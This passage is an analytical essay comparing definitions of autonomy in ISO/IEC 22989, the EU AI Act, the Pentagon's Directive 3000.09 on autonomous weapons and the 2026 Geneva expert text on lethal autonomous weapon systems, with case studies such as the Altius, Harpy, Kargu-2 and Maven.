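ISO/IEC 22989 became a European standard in June 2023, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) records. CEN and CENELEC are European standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, also writes the standards that support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* explains that these standards should give manufacturers a "presumption of conformity". Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

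ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary and doesn't include instructions for overseeing a system, so following it alone doesn't show compliance with Article 14. The danger is that engineers and auditors will use its definitions when they apply the Act or a supporting standard.

A recruitment tool that rejects applicants without human involvement has a high "level of autonomy" in the Act's sense, which under Article 14 should count in favour of strong oversight. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the same tool has no autonomy, because it cannot change its own goal. A tool that only drafts a shortlist has none either, so autonomy in this sense does not help to decide how much oversight each tool needs.

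The same reading of Article 3(1), which requires an AI system to operate with some autonomy, would mean that hardly any software is an AI system under the Act. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, since the Act's own threshold is very low and a standard cannot change a law. But engineers will make most decisions about oversight long before a court sees them. There is still time to prevent the mistake, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet.

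A simple remedy is to treat the Act's "autonomy" as the standard's "automation", which ISO/IEC's note on AI systems comes close to suggesting. This works for Article 3(1) but less well for Article 14, because the standard's levels of automation leave it unclear how to rate a capable system that has to wait for approval.

### What the European committee has done

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU prefers international standards, but new European ones will give guidance where the international ones don't match the Act. For example, the Commission thinks the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, don't match the quality management that the Act requires.

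JTC 21 is now writing a separate European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. It had planned to cover oversight in the same document as logging and transparency, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2025). The public could comment on the draft from August to October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes it as providing "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for overseeing AI systems. The committee can therefore define terms specifically for Article 14, although the published scope doesn't mention autonomy.

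It also plans a guide to how its standards fit together, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, which will include an overview of key terms. The guide would be a good place to warn readers about the two meanings, but it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

Keeping the international vocabulary out of European standards entirely would be difficult. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that most of the 11 documents on AI that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the European standards build on technical foundations from the international committees. A European standard that refers to ISO/IEC 22989 for its general terms could bring back the strict ISO/IEC definition of autonomy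 unless it includes its own.

### The case for a strict term

Defenders of ISO/IEC 22989 can reply that the problem is loose use of "autonomous". Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, notes that people speak of autonomous driving when a car takes over some driving tasks, although strictly this is automated or at best highly automated driving. SAE also prefers "driving automation" in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A buyer who hears that a machine is autonomous may assume it can handle any situation and so stop watching it. If the word applies only to systems that can change their own goals, a manufacturer cannot honestly use it to sell a robot that fetches shelves.

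ISO and IEC have been fairly consistent in reserving "autonomous" for systems that choose their own goals. Their 2024 specification on keeping AI under control is titled *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. The strict definition also keeps a separate name for machines that choose their own goals, which would deserve more alarm than a robot that chooses its own route.

This argument is good for advertising and engineering, where a committee can ask people to change their language. It is weaker for the AI Act, because the legislators chose the looser meaning and the standard has to serve the law as it is. JTC 21 could keep the strict definition for general use and add a sentence to its oversight standard explaining that "level of autonomy" means something different in Article 14. It would then have to explain how to measure that level, which neither the Act nor ISO/IEC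 22989 does.

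## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The technical standards define autonomy for robots and software in general, but the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025, defines it for weapons, based on who selects a target for attack. This definition is in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that determines which weapons need approval from senior officials. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department replaced it with a revised version in January 2023.

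The revision was modest. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, wrote that the new text did not radically change the old one. The department's announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), presented the revision as a clarification. Neither version bans autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

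### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To select a target is to identify it for attack, and to engage it is to attack it. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, had "human operator", but the meaning is the same because the 2023 version defines an operator as a person.

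The directive has three categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches them with the informal names in the last column.

| Category | Who selects the target | Operator's role once the weapon is active | Informal name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The weapon | None needed | Human out of the loop |
| Operator-supervised (a kind of autonomous weapon) | The weapon | Can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Human on the loop |
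| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Decides which targets the weapon may attack | Human in the loop |

Even a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only what the operator selected. So a missile's category can depend on how its crew uses it.

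The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model, picked the area and launched the drone.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that chose and attacked enemy computer networks by itself would therefore need no approval under it.

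### Senior review and its exemptions

All weapons the directive covers must go through testing and legal review. Most autonomous ones also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research.

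The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, with the same limit;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

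The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The review does not cover early research, because formal development starts only after a preliminary design or, in large programmes, at a set milestone.

The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, which makes them a design test. The directive partly addresses the usual weakness of such a test, which is that users depart from the design. Commanders must get the senior approval required for non-exempt weapons before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent rule for a purchasing office that buys a model to draft orders and then lets it place them unattended.

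### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to build every weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

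The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who studies an area, decides that a weapon is suitable and launches it may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then selects its own targets. Much of the judgment can therefore consist of setting limits in advance. To support this, the directive requires weapons to be designed to finish their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or to stop or request operator input if they cannot.

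Officials have repeatedly described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a person to authorise an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, corrected this mistake. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but the directive has a category for weapons that work without one.

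### Able to attack alone, or set to?

The word "can" in the definition has two readings. It may mean that the weapon is able to select and attack a target alone, whether or not anyone lets it, which would make the definition a test of capability. Or it may mean that its operators have set it up to do so without further approval, which would make the definition a test of delegation. A drone that could pick its own targets but waits for an operator's consent would be autonomous under the first reading but not the second.

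The directive's text supports both readings. "Once activated" suggests that the definition applies to the weapon as it runs on a particular mission. The Congressional Research Service leans this way, since it bases the definitions mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the weapon is. But the directive also requires senior review for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". A weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review even if its crews never use that mode, which is sensible because they could easily switch it on.

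The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so the category depends on what a weapon is designed to do. A weapon that is able to select targets on its own, but whose makers intend that it never should, can therefore meet the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would probably be exempt from senior review, unless officials decided that the software setting that prevents it from selecting targets was really a second mode.

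Outsiders can't tell how officials settle such cases. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence news site, that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress knows more, since the department must report to it each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and notify it of waivers.

On either reading, a weapon doesn't have to choose targets well to count as autonomous. A drone that often mistakes tractors for tanks still selects and engages targets. The definition therefore avoids the flaw of a capability test that would exclude weapons that choose badly.

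### The Altius, the Kargu-2 and the Harpy

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, discusses several drones that are hard to classify. Two are foreign, so the directive wouldn't apply to their users, but they are good tests of its wording.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups under one operator. Just Security describes the Altius as able to carry out the entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack each target. The Altius is therefore autonomous if the term refers to what the drone can do, but semi-autonomous, with no need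 for senior review, if it refers to what the operator delegates to it.

Both the classification of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone and the facts of its use are disputed. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM denies. The lack of a data link wouldn't prove that it had, because some drones can keep pursuing a target that an operator chose before the connection failed. Just Security cites early versions of the American Switchblade 600, which a person piloted until the final dive. If the Kargu-2 did choose its own targets in Libya, STM's description of how it should work would not reliably indicate what its users let it do.

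The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters. Its capabilities are narrow by current standards, but Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because "enemy radars" is a general class of targets, and a Harpy that searches an area for them selects which one to attack. If a crew has already located one radar and launches the Harpy when no other is within its range, the weapon has the same capabilities but resembles a homing missile whose crew relies on tactics to ensure it finds only the selected target. A lawyer could call that use semi-autonomous.

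| Drone | What it is able to do | How people use it | Capability reading | Delegation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altius | Whole mission, including the attack | Operator decides on each attack, according to Anduril | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Disputed | Unclear | Autonomous if it chose its targets in Libya |
| Harpy | Find and attack radars | Search an area for any radar | Autonomous | Autonomous |
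| Harpy | Find and attack radars | Attack one radar that the crew has located | Autonomous | Arguably semi-autonomous |

### A tank formation that breaks up

A weapon's category can change during a flight. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Just Security asks whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would be responsible if they hit something unlawfully.

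Whether the drones select targets themselves depends largely on what they can recognise. If they have tracked each tank since the brigade selected the formation, they are still attacking what a person chose. If they recognise only the tank's model, they will attack any tank of that model, including one that was never in the formation. A model is a general class, so the drones would then be selecting targets themselves, even though nobody has changed their software or orders.

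The design rule on time and area is a partial answer. If the swarm can't complete the attack as the commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator, and if jamming has cut the radio link, it can only stop. But the commander may have intended either "those tanks" or "whatever tanks are in that valley". The rule helps only if someone settled which target was meant before launch and the drones can apply that distinction.

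### Maven and software that proposes targets

The directive covers software that finds targets for people to approve in much less detail. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made it a program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans.

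American forces used Maven in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds. Many people may have worked on targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone considered each one.

One American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Its causes are disputed. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Newsweek cites press reports, sourced to US officials, that also blame ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven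 reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Whatever the cause, the directive's senior review would probably not have applied to any part of such an operation. The directive covers only weapon systems, and software that just proposes targets is arguably not one. The missile is exempt because a person selected its target, which makes it semi-autonomous at most. If that person accepts the software's suggestions without checking them, the software has in effect made the selection, but the paperwork still records the choice as the operator's.

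This is a gap, because a main purpose of the directive is to prevent "unintended engagements", its term for attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Before a system is fielded, the review also requires officials to verify that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. This check is relevant to outdated information, but nobody knows whether applying it to Maven would have saved the school.

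A defender of the directive could argue that it covers weapons and that other rules govern intelligence software. The law of war applies to every strike, and the Pentagon has general principles for the responsible use of AI. But the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which reports on a government audit.

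### Anthropic and "fully autonomous weapons"

A contract dispute made the definition of an autonomous weapon a public matter in February 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Anthropic. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

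The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He used a claim about capability to support a limit on delegated authority, and by that reasoning the limit could be lifted once the models were reliable enough.

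The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the department wanted the right to use AI for "all lawful purposes", so that a supplier could not put operations and troops at risk. For the Pentagon, the issue was who decides what a military system may do. Parnell's assurance was compatible with this demand, but it described current plans. US policy permits autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful purposes would have allowed them if the plans changed.

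The directive has no category called "fully autonomous". The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop. It treats operator-supervised weapons separately, although the directive counts them as autonomous too. Anthropic's exception could therefore have covered more or fewer weapons, depending on whose definition the contract used. Under any of these definitions, it would not have covered a model that proposes targets for a person to approve, the kind of use at issue in Iran. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude inside an autonomous weapon.

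On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. A district court provisionally sided with the company in March, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend the measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the April decision undid the earlier ruling.

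### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 the president signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that, to keep up with AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities". It doesn't define autonomy or explain how the directive's definitions should change.

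The memorandum also requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend, which would settle much of the Anthropic dispute in the Pentagon's favour. Every AI technology that national security agencies adopt must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. This is close to requiring human oversight, and it applies to Maven whether or not Maven is a weapon system.

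Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents to get US forces expelled from their bases. One of his six questions was how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations" from AI software, which the current directive leaves out. He asked for answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that he had not received a reply.

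### How far to widen the definition

CSIS wants the rewrite to cover software. It proposes to define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention once activated, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Its evidence comes largely from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides and each army needs software to coordinate them. CSIS expects that such software will soon choose targets and order attacks without a person in the loop. A definition applied only to the drone would then leave out the software that makes the decision.

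The wording would make clear that "can" refers to capability. The Altius would count as autonomous even while an operator approves every attack, and so would a program connected to missile launchers that waits for consent before each shot. Officials would then know about these systems before anyone removed the approval step, which is the usual advantage of a capability test.

It is less clear whether the definition would cover Maven, which can propose a target but can't attack it without being connected to a weapon. If missing connections don't count, because someone could add them later, the definition would cover Maven, but also a capable general-purpose model that the army uses to order spare parts. If they do count, the definition may not cover Maven. CSIS also says the directive should apply to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader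 than its own definition. Software that translates intercepted messages or schedules fuel deliveries can lead to a kill if someone acts on its output.

Putting all of these through senior review would be overreach, and would slow the rapid adoption that CSIS also recommends. Keeping the present exemptions, however, could leave too few systems under review. Maven's operators select the targets, so the department could classify it as semi-autonomous and excuse it from the review, although it would still have to meet the directive's testing rules. A wider definition therefore needs new exemptions.

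Just Security argues for smaller changes. It proposes that the Pentagon keep the three categories, explain how they apply to existing weapons and state how tightly an operator must define a specific target group. The Pentagon would also say which category covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. In Just Security's view, a weapon is autonomous only if it is both "able and authorized" to select and attack targets alone. This would settle how to classify the Altius, which would be semi-autonomous as long as its operators must approve each attack.

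That approach would change less of the existing system and would resolve cases like the scattered tanks. But Just Security added the word "authorized", which isn't in the directive's definition, and including it would weaken the rule that a weapon with an unused autonomous mode needs review. Just Security identifies the same problem with targeting software as CSIS does, but doesn't propose any wording.

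Some senators prefer to sort systems by how much human judgment they need. A bill from Senator Chris Coons would require the department to do this, based on the risk to its staff and to civilians, for any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" it uses, with some exceptions (U.S. Senate, 2026). Such a rule could cover a targeting program even if nobody called it a weapon. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of a bill by Coons and Senator Jack Reed in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require covered systems to let operators supervise and stop them and to record how they selected targets. The draft doesn't specify what the person's judgment has to consist of, as NOTUS points out, so an operator with a stop button and three seconds per target might still satisfy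 it. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

### After the September deadline

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No new version of the directive was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available, and nobody outside the government can say how the definitions will change. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. By law it must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

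*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced plans for the command on 30 September, and that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. The command's mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", a term that also covers drones steered by a person using remote control, which would not count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

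## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive applies only to the American armed forces. Governments discuss the same weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. For years the experts could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. On 4 September 2026 they adopted a common description based on what a weapon can do, with an exception that depends on how people use it.

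### Definitions that hardly any weapon meets

British military doctrine from 2017 defined a system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could work out how to bring about the desired result. Under the doctrine, people might still oversee such a system, so this was a test of capability, with a very high threshold. The Israeli Harpy searches for enemy radars by comparing the signals it receives with a library of known radar types. It would not qualify, because it cannot understand why its commander wants the radars destroyed.

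*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the UK's reasoning about the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected ships since 1980 and that more than twenty states besides the US have adopted. The Phalanx can search for incoming missiles and aircraft, identify which ones are threats, track them, fire and check whether it hit, all without input from an operator. In April 2018 the UK told the experts that such systems can detect a target from parameters that a controller has set, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. The UK therefore did not consider them autonomous.

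China set a different high bar. Its 2018 working paper listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- a payload big enough to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- no way to stop it once it has started;
- indiscriminate effects, so that it kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets;
- "evolution", meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

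If a weapon must have all five features to belong to this class, the class is probably empty. A drone with an off switch wouldn't qualify. A landmine comes closer than most drones, since nobody controls it once it is in the ground and it can't tell a soldier from a child, but it doesn't learn. Learning, the last feature, resembles the requirement in ISO/IEC 22989 that an autonomous system be able to change its own goal. A ban on this class would also add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. In 2022 China used similar features to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons it wanted to ban, and it classed weapons that stay under human control as "acceptable".

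Either definition would let a government condemn autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned. Both would also exclude the weapons that pose most of the present risk. A drone that searches a town for vehicles of a certain shape can kill the wrong people without understanding anyone's intent. That risk remains even if, as a defender could argue, a high bar keeps the talks focused on new kinds of machine and leaves alone the defences that navies have relied on for decades.

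In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK parliament, also criticised the British definition. The committee found it out of step with those of most other governments, warned that this weakened the UK's part in international debates, and asked for a change. The government refused at first, but later stopped using the definition without replacing it. In December 2023 a second Lords committee was surprised to learn that the UK had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. Ministers argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and could hinder the international talks.

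At the Geneva talks in May 2023, the UK joined the US and five other states in proposing draft articles on lethal weapons that "can identify, select, and engage targets" and need nothing more from an operator after activation. This wording, which Sari quotes, is close to the Pentagon's and doesn't mention understanding or intent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, uses a much broader definition. It covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention", which includes the Harpy and a Phalanx that fires automatically. Because this definition describes what a weapon does in operation, it is closer to a delegation test than the British definition was. The same Phalanx falls outside it when the gun waits for an officer's consent before each engagement.

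The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) suggested that the experts consider whether concerns about autonomous weapons are "fundamentally about the type of weapon system" or about how people use it. Its example was a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. A crew could fire it at one tank that they have seen, or into a valley where they expect to find some. Because the weapon is the same in both cases, only a test of how it is used can tell them apart.

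### What it means to select a target

Most of these definitions depend on the verb "select", which has no authoritative definition. Sari, a professor of international law, looks for its meaning in military practice. When NATO plans an attack in advance, choosing the target is a long process, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider.
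2. Intelligence staff find particular people or objects and gather information on each.
3. Reviewers check the quality of the intelligence and whether each target is lawful.
4. Commanders rank the targets and approve some for attack.
5. The crew confirms that what it is about to attack is the approved target.

No weapon in service does all of this by itself. Sari is not persuaded that even the Turkish Kargu-2 did so in Libya, because the UN panel that described it as having a "fire, forget and find" capability didn't establish that the drone developed and validated its own targets. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates does none of it, and the weapons that matter for the law lie between these extremes. People choose the Harpy's target category, enemy radars, and the area it searches. The weapon then finds a particular radar, matches it to its library and attacks. People therefore do part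 of the selecting even with a weapon that everyone would call autonomous, so "without human intervention" cannot mean that they had no part in it.

The experts spent years on the verbs. Sari traces the successive versions, which the table sets out with their effects.

| Version | Functions that make a weapon autonomous | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | "identification, selection or engagement" | One function seems to be enough |
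| August 2024 draft | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks | All three, but supporting systems count too |
| November 2024 draft | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Engagement plus one of the others |
| May 2025 draft | "select and engage" | The chair explained that "select" includes identifying |
| December 2025 and June 2026 drafts | "identify, select, and engage" | All three |

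Governments that wanted "or" feared loopholes, while those that wanted "and" did not want the text to restrict weapons that armies already use lawfully. With "and", handing any one of the functions to a person could take a weapon outside the definition. If "select" means the final approval of a target, an operator who approves everything the software proposes without looking at it would be enough to exclude the weapon.

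Sari accepts that this worry is valid but doesn't think "or" solves it. If people do all the identifying or all the selecting, they have in effect chosen the target beforehand, and the weapon only carries out the attack. Sari would return to "select and engage", define "select" as everything from finding a target to approving it, and then examine which parts of that work people do before launch and which they leave to the weapon.

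That division of labour is a question of delegated authority, and it describes the risk better than any list of verbs. But it would be an awkward test of which weapons a treaty covers, because the division can change with every mission. An official deciding whether a drone needs an export licence can't know how the buyer will divide the work.

It is more useful for deciding what the people involved must do. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual object the weapon will hit. Rocket launchers are military targets as a class, but the vehicle in front of a sensor could be a lorry. A commander who sends out a drone to look for launchers therefore can't finish the check beforehand. Part of it has to happen during the flight, and if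 nobody is watching, it depends on how well the drone distinguishes launchers from lorries. So the more selection a commander delegates, the more the lawfulness of the attack depends on the weapon's capability.

### From "can" to "is capable of"

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Because the description covers a combination, the functions may be spread over several machines. If a program on a truck finds the targets and orders simple drones to attack them, the program and the drones can meet the description together, even though neither would alone. This partly addresses the concern in Washington that defining only the drone leaves out the software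 that makes the decision.

A program that only proposes targets to people, as Palantir's Maven does, falls outside the draft definition because it doesn't attack anything. The August 2024 draft might have covered it, since it included systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the November 2024 draft dropped that clause.

The word "can" could mean either ability or permission, as it could in the Pentagon's directive. Some governments also wanted to base the description on the maker's purpose. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, records Ireland's objection that adding "designed to" would create another loophole.

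The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, settled these points on the last day. By then the text that he put on the screen for paragraph 25 of the report used the words "is capable of". A United Nations transcript, which is automatic and not an official record, has him reading out the understandings on which the group had worked:

- The words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement.
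- The description does not depend on the purpose for which someone designed the system, or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals of that kind and not adopted them.
- "What matters is what a system is capable of doing."

When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, mainly about other paragraphs. The group then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that allows a meeting to finish after its deadline. It adopted the report that night, officially on 4 September, although according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

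Paragraph 25 is therefore a capability test, and the group rejected a design test in its place. Suppose a company sells a surveillance drone that can also drop grenades on people it recognises. The brochure may describe the grenades as an option for use under an operator's control. Neither the brochure nor the drone's primary function would exclude it from paragraph 25 if it can carry out the whole attack alone, although the maker's intentions would count under the Pentagon's directive.

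The chair's statement isn't part of the paragraph. If governments later turn the text into a treaty, lawyers could cite the statement as evidence of what the drafters meant, but a government that dislikes the statement could argue that it agreed only to the written words.

The same reading affects the long argument about the word "lethal". South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the opening of the paragraph, while Panama objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death. As a compromise, the December draft said that a system still fits the description even if people use it in a way that only damages objects or injures people. Since "is capable of" also applies to how a system engages its target, a gun that could kill a pilot should count as lethal even while firing only at missiles.

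### A class of targets or a specific group

The exception is in subparagraph A. Under its first sentence in the June 2026 draft, a weapon still fit the description even if a person had decided on a set of potential targets or their characteristics. An army can't exclude the Harpy by pointing out that a person chose "enemy radars". The second sentence excluded a system "when" the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". This was meant to help governments with homing missiles, which may steer themselves but attack what the crew picked.

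The phrase "group of targets" was vague enough to undo the first sentence, since all the radars in a province could count as a group. The chair proposed "specific group of targets", but the Red Cross, Bangladesh, Panama and others preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the chair's wording might still let the system pick out individual targets within a broader category, whereas "group of specific targets" makes it clear that a person has determined each one. South Korea and Spain thought the chair's wording was clear enough.

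The chair's word order prevailed, with an explanation for the record. A specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they identified. A category or class within which the system itself determines what to attack is not a specific group, so a weapon that searches for members of a class still fits the description.

This settles the easy cases but not what happens when a group changes. Suppose a brigade picks out a column of twelve tanks, and a thirteenth joins it after launch. The drones may attack all thirteen if the target is the column, but if the target is the original twelve tanks, they must be able to recognise the thirteenth and avoid attacking it. Brazil, with support from Ireland and several others, wanted the exception to take account of the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment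 becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. The scattered tank formation in the debate over the Pentagon's directive is an example of this.

The second sentence is also hard to reconcile with the chair's statement that only capability matters, because what the crew determined before an attack is a fact about that attack, not about the weapon. The American Altius drone can carry out an entire mission, including the attack, but according to its maker an operator decides on each target. If the exception applies attack by attack, the description covers the Altius only when the operator lets it choose the target. If the exception is limited to weapons that can only hit targets a crew has picked, the description always covers the Altius. The word "when" in the June draft favours the first reading, while the chair's statement favours the second. New Zealand asked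 the others to read the sentence narrowly, so that it wouldn't exempt such systems or uses from relevant safeguards.

### Nominal supervisors and air defence

Paragraph 25 tests what a weapon is capable of, so a government can't avoid the rules simply by putting an operator at a console. If a drone picks out people and waits for the operator's click, it should have the same capabilities as it would without the click, provided the approval step is only a setting. If removing that step would require a different weapon, the drone arguably lacks the capability. The paragraph gives no rule for telling the two cases apart.

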